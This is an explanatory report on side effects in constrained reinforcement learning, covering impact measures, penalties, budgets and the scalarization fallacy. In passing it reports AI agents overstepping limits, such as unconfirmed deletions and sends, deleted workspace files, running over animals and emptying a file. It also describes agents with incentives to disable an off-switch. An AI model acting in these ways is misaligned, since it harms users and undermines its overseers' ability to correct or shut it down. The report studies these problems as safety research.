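# Task reward and side effects in constrained policy learning: can training reach a safe optimal policy without losing reward?

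## The problem and the concepts it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment and receives a numerical score, the reward, for what it does. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. The designer usually bases the reward only on the task, so the agent may cause side effects, which are changes to its surroundings that the task did not call for. The question is whether training can produce an agent that keeps its side effects within a limit and still does the task as well as possible.

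### Where the problem comes from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example of a side effect, in which a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can subtract reward for breaking it, but the robot could also damage many other things, such as the walls and the electrical sockets, and listing them all may not be feasible. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so the agent may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. The paper suggests that the designer's objective should be closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". One of its tentative remedies is to give the agent a limited budget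 of impact.

A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) made the example runnable. In its side-effects environment, the agent moves left, right, up or down on a small grid. Reaching the goal cell earns 50 points, and every step subtracts 1. A box stands in the way. On the short route, the agent pushes the box down to a spot from which it cannot push it back. On a longer route, it pushes the box to the right and can still undo the move. The reward does not depend on the box. A second score, which the agent never sees, subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner.

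Leike and colleagues at DeepMind trained two then-recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to earn high reward but ignored whether the box could be moved back. The researchers did not blame the algorithms, which had no mechanism for dealing with a score they could not observe. The fault was in the reward, and more training does not fix that kind of fault. An agent that fails to reach the goal loses reward and can learn from the loss, but it loses no reward for leaving the box stuck.

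Another gridworld in the same suite is more directly relevant to learning under a limit. A robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island. At every step it receives its reward and its distance from the nearest water, and the designers wanted that distance to stay above zero even during training. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but neither had a procedure for using the distance measurement, and they stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning.

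The same worry applies to language models that operate tools. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trace it from reinforcement learning to tool-using agents. They built a simulated office in which every tool is labelled by its effect on the world. The most serious label, "destructive", covers anything the agent cannot take back, such as sending an email, since the recipients have read it. On one of their test sets, a small open model made 94 deletions and sends that the user had not confirmed, before any training on their data. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) reports a stranger case, in which the auditors told an agent to "protect the environment" and it deleted some of the files in its workspace. This is a less clear example than the vase, because the agent may have taken "environment" to mean the computer's, in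 which case the deletion was its interpretation of the task and not a side effect.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the structure of the vase example but adds a fuel penalty for avoiding harm. Language models drive tractors to bring in corn, and when an animal blocks the route, the model can drive over it with no penalty or swerve, which usually uses 2 units of fuel. When the instructions listed morality among the scoring criteria, the share of animals that a model chose to run over ranged from 0.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) to 98.8% (GPT-4o mini). Without that line, it rose above 84% in all six reasoning models in the comparison. Hitting a rock did carry a fuel penalty, and all nine models steered around almost every rock, so they understood the penalties. Terra had the best harvest of the nine and killed only three animals in all. Swerving evidently sacrificed little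 in this game, and the models that drove over animals gained little by it. However, none of the models had been trained on the harvest score, so the benchmark measures how models behave under instructions, not what training on a reward produces.

### States, actions and policies

The usual model of acting over time is the Markov decision process, which came out of operations research in the 1950s. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. In the box gridworld, it consists of the agent's cell and the box's cell. An action is a move available to the agent. For every state and action, the process specifies a reward and the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. So anything that affects the future or the score has to be part of the state. If the state left out the box's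 position, the process could not include a penalty for a badly placed box.

A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action, while a random policy spreads it over several, so two runs from the same state may differ.

To compare policies one adds up the reward over a run. Most formulations discount the later terms: they multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value that Leike and colleagues used in training, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a run never ends, since rewards of at most $R_{\max}$ per step cannot add up to more than $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Chance enters through the policy and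 through the environment, so the sum varies from run to run. What the agent has to maximise is the average over all possible runs, the expected discounted sum:

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $r$ is the task reward.

In most current agents the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$. Policy gradient methods train it by climbing a slope. The algorithm runs the current policy for a while and estimates from the recorded runs how the expected reward would change if each parameter moved slightly. It then shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that raises expected reward:

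$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta J_r(\pi_\theta)$$

The factor $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The update makes actions that led to more reward than usual more probable. The method learns from experience and doesn't need a model of the environment, but each estimate of the slope is noisy and is accurate only near the current policy.

### The constrained problem

Nothing so far distinguishes a broken vase from an intact one. The remedy is a second number. Alongside the reward, each state and action now carries a side-effect cost $c(s,a)$, which is zero or positive, and a policy has an expected discounted cost $J_c(\pi)$, which one computes exactly as one computes expected reward. The designer also sets a budget $d$. The problem, in the notation of *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026), is then:

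$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

A policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible. The feasible policy with the highest task reward is the best safe policy, or constrained optimum. The policy with the highest task reward if cost is ignored is the unconstrained optimum. A decision process with such budgets is a constrained Markov decision process. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) credits the idea to Kallenberg (1983), Ross (1985) and Altman (1999), so Amodei and colleagues' two informal suggestions, a constraint and a budget, already had an exact form.

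*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses reward to measure task performance and cost to measure safety. It also gives cost its own discount factor. If costs are discounted by 1% per step, a vase that breaks at step 100 uses only 37% as much of the budget as one that breaks immediately, so an agent can break more things within the limit by breaking them later. A designer who thinks breakage matters equally whenever it happens will want a cost discount factor very close to 1, or no discounting in tasks that end.

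### A robot with two routes

A very small case is enough to show how reward, cost and budget interact. A robot has to deliver a box, and it makes a single choice:

| Choice | Task reward | Side-effect cost |
|---|---|---|
| Take the shortcut and break a vase | 10 | 1 |
| Take the detour | 8 | 0 |
| Stand idle | 0 | 0 |

The budget is 0.25. There is one state and each run lasts one step, so discounting plays no part.

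Suppose a designer trains the robot on task reward alone, using a policy that leaves out idling and has a single parameter $\theta$. The robot takes the shortcut with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and the detour otherwise, so its expected reward is $10p + 8(1-p) = 8 + 2p$. At $\theta = 0$, it takes each route half the time and its expected reward is 9. The slope of expected reward with respect to $\theta$ is $2p(1-p)$, which equals 0.5 at this point, so a step of size 1 moves $\theta$ to 0.5 and $p$ to about 0.62. The slope is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so further steps move the policy towards always taking the shortcut. The starting policy was already over the budget, with an expected cost of 0.5, and each update takes it further over.

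With the budget in force, the shortcut is out as a fixed choice, since its cost of 1 is four times the limit. The detour is feasible and earns 8. But the robot can do better by leaving the matter partly to chance. If it takes the shortcut with probability 0.25 and the detour with probability 0.75, then

- expected reward is $0.25 \times 10 + 0.75 \times 8 = 8.5$;
- expected cost is $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.25$, which meets the budget exactly.

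This is why the definition should include random policies. An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, so randomizing cannot increase the reward. Randomizing can help when there is a budget, and in this example it raises the reward by half a point.

To earn that half point, the robot accepts a one-in-four chance of breaking the vase on each run, so over a hundred deliveries the owner should expect about 25 broken vases. No single run costs 0.25, because that figure is an average. The constraint holds on average but does not limit the cost of any single delivery. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) raises the same objection for language-model agents, noting that a limit on expected cost does not directly express whether each request stays within its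 budget.

### Why one question needs several answers

Whether the robot can be safe "without losing reward" has no single answer yet, even with every number on the table.

The example assumes that a broken vase has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. If scuffs on the floor also counted, the detour might exceed the budget too. Real environments don't come with costs already specified, and researchers have proposed several ways to define them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) outlines how these proposals developed, from penalties on large or irreversible changes to measures of which states the agent can still reach and which other goals it could still pursue. If the measure is poor, an agent can stay within its budget and still cause harmful side effects.

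The form of the limit matters as much as its size. A limit of 0.25 on the average allows the lottery between the two routes. A rule that no vase may ever break forbids the lottery, so the robot must take the detour and earns 8 points. Many people would want the second rule for harms worse than a broken vase, and they would have to accept the lower reward.

Whether a safe policy loses reward depends on which policy it is compared with. The lottery, which is the safe policy here, earns 8.5. That is less than the robot earns when it ignores the vase but more than it earns when it never takes the shortcut.

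A best safe policy may not exist. The robot always has one, because the detour breaks nothing. If every option, including standing idle, broke more than the budget allowed, there would be no feasible policy for training to find. Much of the theory on this point uses Lagrange multipliers, which are penalty weights that an algorithm adjusts until the constraint holds.

Training may never reach the best safe policy, even when one exists. For the robot, that policy is a single number, $p = 0.25$, which can be worked out by hand. A neural network has many parameters, and its training relies on noisy estimates of the slope and has to stop at a point where more reward is available just beyond the limit. Such training can overshoot the budget, retreat and overshoot again, so that the average over the whole run looks right but the final policy does not.

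## What counts as a side effect and how it is measured

The two-route robot example started with numbers already assigned to side effects. To assign them, a designer has to decide which changes the agent caused and how much each one matters.

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) use "side effect" only for unwanted effects that would remain if a perfect optimiser found the best policy for the given reward. If a robot hits a vase while it is still learning to steer, that is a separate problem, called safe exploration. Impact measures, which score how much an agent changes its surroundings, are meant to correct the reward itself.

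### Baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split an impact measure into two parts. The baseline is the state with which one compares the actual state. The deviation is the rule that turns the difference into a number. They subtract that number from the task reward at every step:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

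Here $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ is the deviation and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. A designer could also use $d$ as the side-effect cost and set a budget for it.

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works well where nothing moves except the agent. Elsewhere, it penalizes the agent for changes it did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands, an example from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019). It can also give the agent a reason to prevent those changes, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. They built a gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The starting state cannot be restored once the customer has eaten, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt, and some of their trained agents did so.

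The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by taking it. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore does best to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Undoing its own useful work to get closer to the baseline is called offsetting.

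Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It is the state that would have followed if the agent had acted as it did up to the current step and then done nothing for that step. The rescue then counts once, when it happens, and returning the vase does not reduce the penalty. This baseline also fits the constrained decision process because it depends only on the present state and action. The inaction baseline changes over time, so the state would have to include a clock.

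The stepwise version can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break whether or not the agent acted at that step. The usual remedy is a rollout, in which a model of the environment simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state. The penalty compares the two futures.

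Rollouts can still leave an agent with no incentive to undo a harmful action, as *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows. In its example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts the broken vase and the agent is penalized. After that, the vase breaks by default, so closing the door brings no reward and the agent walks off. Under the inaction baseline, it would go back and close the door.

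Closing the door is offsetting too, and here the owner wants it. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop, whereas saving the vase on the belt was the whole task. None of these baselines encodes that difference. Krakovna and colleagues prefer the inaction baseline and leave the difference to the task reward, which could pay for every moment in which the rescued vase is intact instead of paying once for the rescue. Lindner and colleagues have three objections:

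- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harm in the states that earn it.
- Many tasks have no finishing state.
- An agent that keeps earning after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off.

The last one looks the most serious because it saves a vase by making the agent harder to control. Lindner and colleagues consider offsetting an unsolved problem.

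### Relative reachability

The most obvious way to score a deviation, checking whether the agent could still return to the baseline state, gives every irreversible effect the same maximum penalty. In the box gridworld of Leike and colleagues, even the careful push to the right is irreversible in the strict sense, because the agent can push the box back but then stands on the other side of it. Both routes receive the maximum penalty, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid the short one. Similarly, breaking a hundred vases scores no worse than breaking one.

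Krakovna and colleagues replace this yes-or-no test with a count of what the agent has put out of reach. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. In the simplest version it is the highest probability with which any policy starting in $x$ ever arrives at $y$. A discounted version also gives less credit to states that take longer to reach. Relative reachability is the average loss over all $n$ states, when $x$ is the actual state and $x'$ is the baseline state:

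$$d_{RR}(x; x') = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{y} \max\big(0,\, R(x'; y) - R(x; y)\big)$$

Their worked example has two vases, which gives four possible states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With both intact, the agent can reach all four. If it breaks the first vase, it can reach only two: the state it is in and the one with both broken. It has lost two of the four states, so the deviation is 1/2. If it breaks both vases, it can reach only one state, so the deviation is 3/4.

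Breaking two vases therefore scores as worse than breaking one, but the second break adds only half as much to the measure as the first. Each break halves the set of reachable states, so a third would add 1/8 and a fourth 1/16.

This matters for the omelette, which Krakovna and colleagues set beside the vase as a hard case. An agent cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a rule against irreversible actions would forbid the dish. Relative reachability gives breaking the eggs a finite penalty. With a suitable penalty weight, the large reward for the omelette outweighs that penalty, while the small gain from walking through a vase does not outweigh the penalty for breaking it. But an irreversible task reduces the penalty for later accidents. If the recipe takes three eggs and the only fragile things in the model are eggs and vases, a vase that the agent knocks over afterwards adds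 1/16, compared with 1/2 if it had broken first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, which would help, but someone would have to supply those weights.

The computation is also heavy because it compares every state with every other. Without approximation, it is feasible in gridworlds but not much beyond them.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure lost opportunities through goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent a set of $n$ auxiliary reward functions, which have nothing to do with the task and may even be random. For each of them, $Q_i^*(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could still expect if it took action $a$ now and then pursued goal $i$ as well as possible. The penalty is the average absolute change in these values compared with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$. In the form that Turner, Ratzlaff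 and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{|\Delta_1| + \dots + |\Delta_n|}{n}, \qquad \Delta_i = Q_i^*(s,a) - Q_i^*(s,\varnothing)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Suppose the two-route robot has four auxiliary goals, each worth 10, and one of them requires the vase. The shortcut reduces the value of that goal from 10 to 0 and leaves the others unchanged, so the average change is 2.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the shortcut is worth 7.5 and the detour, which changes nothing, is worth 8, so the robot takes the detour. If only one goal in ten requires the vase, the average change is 1, the shortcut is worth 9, and the robot breaks the vase. The protection therefore depends on the share of goals that the damage affects. Turner and colleagues argue that real damage affects a great many goals at once, and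 in their gridworlds five random goals were enough.

The penalty uses the absolute value of the change so that it discourages an agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that expects its owners to shut it down can do better on almost every auxiliary goal by disabling the switch, because it would achieve none of them once off. Penalizing only decreases would not discourage this. But penalizing increases as well also discourages the agent from making improvements that its owners would welcome, as Krakovna and colleagues note.

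Even so, the one-step comparison can give too small a penalty for disabling an off-switch. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that has two steps in which to disable the switch, with staying on as the only auxiliary goal. If the agent does nothing at the first step, it could still disable the switch at the second, so the two actions score almost the same and the penalty is only 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would give $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at their discount factor of 0.996. Using a rollout in which the agent keeps doing nothing restores the larger penalty.

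### Future tasks

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues start from the reason why side effects matter: people may want something else from the same surroundings later. They give the agent a bonus for keeping possible future tasks achievable:

$$\text{bonus}(s) = \beta\, D(s)\, \big[F(1)\, V_1^*(s) + F(2)\, V_2^*(s) + \dots\big], \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that the next task is task $i$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the best policy for that task needs from state $s$. The factor $D$ is 1 when the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ before that. If the next task is to put flowers in the vase and takes five steps, its value at $\gamma = 0.99$ is $0.99^5$, or about 0.95. If the vase is broken, the value is 0.

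The bonus on its own brings interference back, because an agent that takes the sushi keeps every sushi-related task open. Krakovna and colleagues use this case to define interference. The agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed and only the bonus left, some policy does better than the default policy of, say, doing nothing. In their smallest example, which has two states, the world moves by default from the first state to the second and cannot return, but the agent can keep it in the first. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent prefers to keep it there unless tasks that need the second state are at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need the first.

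Their solution is an imaginary reference agent that has followed the default policy since the start. Both agents now attempt the future task, and the bonus depends on the slower of the two:

$$V_i^*(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\right]$$

The reference agent can never serve sushi that the customer has already eaten, so that task is always worth 0 and the real agent gains nothing by stealing the dish. The flower task is worth 0.95 if the real agent leaves the vase alone and 0 if it breaks it. The value would stay at 0.95 even if the agent could now do the task in two steps instead of five, because the bonus does not reward improvements. In a deterministic world, this bonus produces the same incentives as relative reachability, and Krakovna and colleagues prove that the agent never gains by interfering. They have no equally practical solution for a world with chance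 events. If a visitor knocks over the vase one time in ten, the agent should leave the visitor alone on those occasions and keep the vase intact on the other nine. This requires comparing what the agent does with what would have happened on that particular occasion, which is possible in a simulator but not obviously possible elsewhere.

### When doing nothing is not safe

All of these measures, except with the starting-state baseline, need a definition of "doing nothing". For a car on a winding road, it means letting go of the wheel. Krakovna and colleagues raised this case in 2018. The default outcome at every moment is a crash, so a driver that spills coffee over the seats incurs no penalty, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues point out that going back to the inaction baseline may not help, because the agent may have taken over a car that was already moving.

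The 2020 paper offers the partial defence that a baseline describes what happens by default and need not be safe, and that bad outcomes the agent did not cause are not its side effects. This is convincing for a robot that walks past somebody else's accident, but much less so for a driver, whose job is to prevent the default outcome. One could use a better default, such as following the road, but then somebody has to write that policy for each task, and the measure is no longer general.

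Lindner and colleagues also object that the size of a side effect is a poor guide to its harm. They imagine a chemical plant whose controller is rewarded for output and penalised for the mass of waste it releases, relative to an idle plant. If one reaction gives off a lot of harmless oxygen and another gives off a little poison, the penalty steers the controller towards the poison. No penalty weight corrects this, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one does not change the choice of reaction. The same penalty would discourage the controller from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no expense, although Amodei and colleagues had already remarked that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Attainable utility can in principle distinguish good changes from bad ones if the auxiliary goals reflect what people value, but choosing those goals is again reward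 design, with the same room for mistakes.

### Side effects of software agents

Work on language-model agents in 2026 mostly drops the comparison with inaction. *Task Success Is Not Enough* presents a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines a side effect by what the user authorised. If $W(\tau)$ is the set of changes that the agent made during a run $\tau$, the collateral damage is whatever falls outside the permitted set:

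$$CD(\tau) = W(\tau) \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}})$$

$A_{\text{explicit}}$ contains the changes that the user's request covers, and $A_{\text{implicit}}$ adds a few bookkeeping changes. If a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series and it cancels the whole series, the extra cancellations are collateral damage. The omelette is no longer a hard case, since a request for an omelette covers breaking the eggs. This definition also avoids the need to define inaction. However, it only covers changes that the agent made, so failing to close the front door would not count. It also does not grade damage by severity, apart from a label for damage that people outside the workspace can see.

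Eleven models met the user's goal in 89.2% of runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs contained an unauthorised change. The 12.8% figure includes 45 tasks with an ambiguous request. The benchmark sets no goal for these tasks, so every run counts as a success, and it counts any change made before a clarifying question as a violation. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs contained an unauthorised change, which is the better estimate of how often useful work comes with a side effect.

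*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) attaches two programs to each coding task, one to check whether the agent did the task and one to check for a particular harm. In one case, the user wants a script that appends one file's contents to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same lines again. The agent meets this requirement by emptying the source file. Frontier agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without the harm. The 37% does not describe ordinary use, because Chen, Wei and colleagues searched for requests that led an agent into harm and kept the 150 best. The figure can also be too high, because a run that avoids the one harm being checked may have done other damage.

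### How the measure sets the price of safety

Suppose now that the recipient keeps the two-route robot's box, so the robot cannot undo the delivery. The four possible states differ in whether the box is delivered and whether the vase is broken. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline gives the detour a deviation of 1/2, because the robot can no longer reach the two states in which the box is undelivered. The shortcut makes three states unreachable, so its deviation is 3/4. A third designer, whose measure counts only scuffs on the floor, would give both routes a penalty of zero.

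| Choice | Task reward | Cost: vase only | Cost: relative reachability | Cost: floor only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Detour | 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stand idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward of the best safe policy at budget 0.25 | | 8.5 | 4 | 10 |

Under relative reachability, the robot's best policy is to take the detour half the time and stand idle otherwise, which earns 4. That is 6 less than always taking the shortcut, mostly because the measure counts the delivery the owner asked for as a side effect. Under the floor-only measure, the robot gives up no reward and breaks the vase on every run. The robot and the room are the same in every column, so a report that safety sacrificed little reward is hard to interpret without knowing which harms were counted.

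A designer using relative reachability could raise the budget to 0.5 so that the robot always takes the detour, but this requires knowing how much of the cost comes from the task itself. Choosing a penalty weight poses the same problem. If only the vase counts, any weight above 2 makes the detour the best choice. Under relative reachability, the weight must be between 8 and 16, because the robot breaks the vase below that range and stands idle above it. If the detour earned 5 instead of 8, no weight would work. Lindner and colleagues warn that designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Here, lowering the weight in steps larger than 8 can skip the working range, so that the robot goes from never moving to breaking the vase.

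## Four ways to state the safety requirement

Once a designer has a measure of side effects, there are at least four ways to use it. Suppose the cost counts only broken vases. The designer can:

- subtract the cost from the task reward at a fixed rate (a penalty);
- limit its average over many runs (a budget on expected cost);
- forbid it on every run (a prohibition);
- rank the two objectives, optimise the first, and optimise the second only as far as a permitted loss on the first, called slack, allows (a priority order).

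These can lead the two-route robot to different policies, and they allow different kinds of accident.

### A fixed penalty

With a penalty weight $\lambda$, the designer looks for the policy that maximises

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi)$$

This is an ordinary Markov decision process with the reward $r - \lambda c$, so any standard algorithm can train on it. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability $p$ and the detour otherwise, its score is

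$$8 + 2p - \lambda p = 8 + (2 - \lambda)\,p$$

The score is linear in $p$. If the weight is below 2, the score rises with $p$ and the robot should always take the shortcut, while above 2 the score falls and it should always take the detour. At exactly 2, every value of $p$ scores 8. The 25% mixture, which is the best safe policy for a budget of 0.25, is then optimal, but so is always taking the shortcut, which exceeds the budget. No weight therefore makes the mixture the only optimum. At a weight of 2 the gradient is also zero everywhere, so only noise would move the policy from its starting point during gradient training.

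A penalty still permits any harm that gains more reward than the penalty removes. A weight of 3 protects the vase when the shortcut earns 10. If the deliveries become more urgent and the shortcut earns 20, it is worth 17 after the penalty, and the robot breaks the vase every time. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) notes that a fixed weight is generally not guaranteed to produce the same policy as a constraint, and that finding a good weight requires slow manual tuning for each problem.

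### A budget on expected cost

A budget limits the amount of harm but doesn't specify how much reward to give up to avoid each unit of it. The limit applies to an average over all runs, including those in which no harm was possible. Csaba Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses a two-state example to show the consequences.

In the left state, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right. In the right state, it can only stay, which earns 1 on both a task score and a safety score. Moving from left to right earns 1 on the task score but −1 on the safety score. The safety score has to average at least 0, and only the first step counts. Let $\beta$ be the probability that the agent starts on the left and $q$ the probability that it stays there. The task score is $\beta(1-q) + (1-\beta)$, so the agent should stay as rarely as the safety requirement allows:

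$$-\beta(1-q) + (1-\beta) \ge 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q^* = \frac{2\beta - 1}{\beta} \quad \text{for } \beta > 0.5$$

If the agent starts on the left 60% of the time, the best policy stays there with probability 1/3. At 75% it stays with probability 2/3, and at 100% it always stays. The best policy changes even though the left state is the same, because runs that start on the right score above the safety requirement, which allows runs that start on the left to score below it. In an ordinary decision process, a single deterministic policy is best from every starting state, so the agent does not need to know how often it starts in each one.

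The two-route robot has the same problem if only one delivery in four goes through the room with the vase. It can then break the vase on every one of those deliveries and still have an average cost of 0.25.

The example also shows how much reward a ban on random policies can sacrifice. When $\beta$ is just above one half, the best safe policy earns almost 1. The only deterministic policy that meets the requirement is to stay put, which earns about 0.5, the lowest score of any policy. By a result that Szepesvári takes from Altman's book on constrained processes, a problem with $n$ constraints always has an optimal policy that randomizes in at most $n$ states, so a problem with a single budget needs randomness in at most one state. Even that may be hard to defend to the people affected, because a random decision is difficult to explain or account for. Szepesvári concedes this, but insisting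 on deterministic policies makes the computation much harder. Deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in general.

### Why the correct multiplier is not enough

The penalty and the budget look as if they should be interchangeable, provided somebody finds the right weight. Szepesvári calls this the scalarization fallacy. In this report's notation, the argument starts from a function that combines the reward, the cost and the budget $d$:

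$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

1. For a policy within the budget, the lowest value of $L$ over all multipliers is the policy's task reward, which it has at $\lambda = 0$. For a policy over the budget, $L$ falls without limit as $\lambda$ grows. The best safe policy is therefore the one whose lowest value of $L$ is highest.
2. Suppose somebody supplies the correct multiplier $\lambda^*$, the one that makes the highest attainable $L$ as low as possible. The best safe policy is among the policies that maximise $L$ at $\lambda^*$.
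3. With $\lambda^*$ fixed, $L$ differs only by a constant from the expected total of the single reward $r - \lambda^* c$. Maximising it is an ordinary decision process.
4. It is tempting to conclude that solving this ordinary process solves the constrained problem.
5. However, an ordinary process with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic optimal policy. If the conclusion were true, every constrained problem would have a deterministic solution too, and the two-state example has none when $\beta$ is between 0.5 and 1.

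The mistake is in step 4. The best safe policy maximises the combined reward, but so do other policies, some of which exceed the budget. For the robot, $\lambda^* = 2$ and $L = 8 + 2p - 2(p - 0.25) = 8.5$ for every $p$, so maximising $L$ does not determine how often the robot should take the shortcut. The multiplier does give the right value, since the best safe policy earns 8.5, and a duality theorem guarantees this match under mild conditions.

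Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Alice knows that Bob picks each move a third of the time, every strategy earns her zero on average, including always playing rock. But if she always plays rock, Bob can beat her by switching to paper. Only the even mixture prevents him from gaining by changing his strategy. In the same way, the robot's score falls if it always takes the shortcut and $\lambda$ rises above 2, or if it always takes the detour and $\lambda$ drops below 2. At $p = 0.25$, the cost equals the budget, so changing $\lambda$ has no effect. Solving a constrained problem therefore means finding a policy that is still optimal when the multiplier can respond to it. Szepesvári thinks gradient methods that keep readjusting the multiplier can do this, so he does not consider methods for single rewards useless.

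### What a single reward can express

Szepesvári was arguing against the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. It holds that all goals can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Szepesvári's argument rules out one way of constructing that reward, so a more sophisticated reward might still do better.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single reward usually cannot express a task with several objectives. Their definition of "express" is demanding. The reward must rank all policies in the same order as the task does, with the states, actions and discount factor unchanged, and it may depend only on the present state and action. Several objectives reduce to such a reward only if the desired ranking is given by a weighted sum of the objectives.

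The robot shows why a budget fails this test. Below $p = 0.25$, more shortcuts are better because they add reward. Above it, fewer are better because the policy is over the limit. The ranking rises and then falls. Any single reward pays some amount $a$ for the shortcut and $b$ for the detour, so its average is $ap + b(1-p)$, and a straight line cannot rise and then fall. Skalse and Abate list the exceptions for a budget:

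- every policy already meets the limit;
- no policy can do better than just reach it;
- the two objectives rank all policies identically.

A strict priority order also fails if at least two of the objectives vary between policies and are neither equivalent nor exact opposites.

If the designer only needs one particular deterministic policy to be the best, a suitable reward always exists, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge. For the robot, the reward could be 1 for the detour and 0 for everything else. But the designer must already know which policy is best to write such a reward. It also gives breaking the vase the same score as standing idle, so it is a poor guide for a robot that is still learning. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the exact optimum.

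*Reward is enough*, by Silver, Singh, Precup and colleagues (2021), is the best-known defence of a single reward. It proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. It argues that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and that a solution to the general problem of maximising reward will also cover special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough*, by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), is a formal reply, which Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley summarise in an essay on safety. The reply accepts that a reward can represent a weighted combination but denies that this is enough, because in some environments no set of weights leads to the best compromise.

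For example, suppose the robot can also walk carefully past the vase, which earns 8.4 at an expected cost of 0.25. If the owner refuses lotteries, this is the best choice within the budget. But it beats the detour only if the weight is below 1.6 and beats the shortcut only if the weight is above about 2.13, so no weight makes it the best of the three. The lottery between the shortcut and the detour does slightly better, earning 8.5 for the same expected cost. When random policies are allowed and the states and actions are finite, every undominated compromise is at least tied for best under some weighting. The objection is therefore strongest when the policy must be deterministic.

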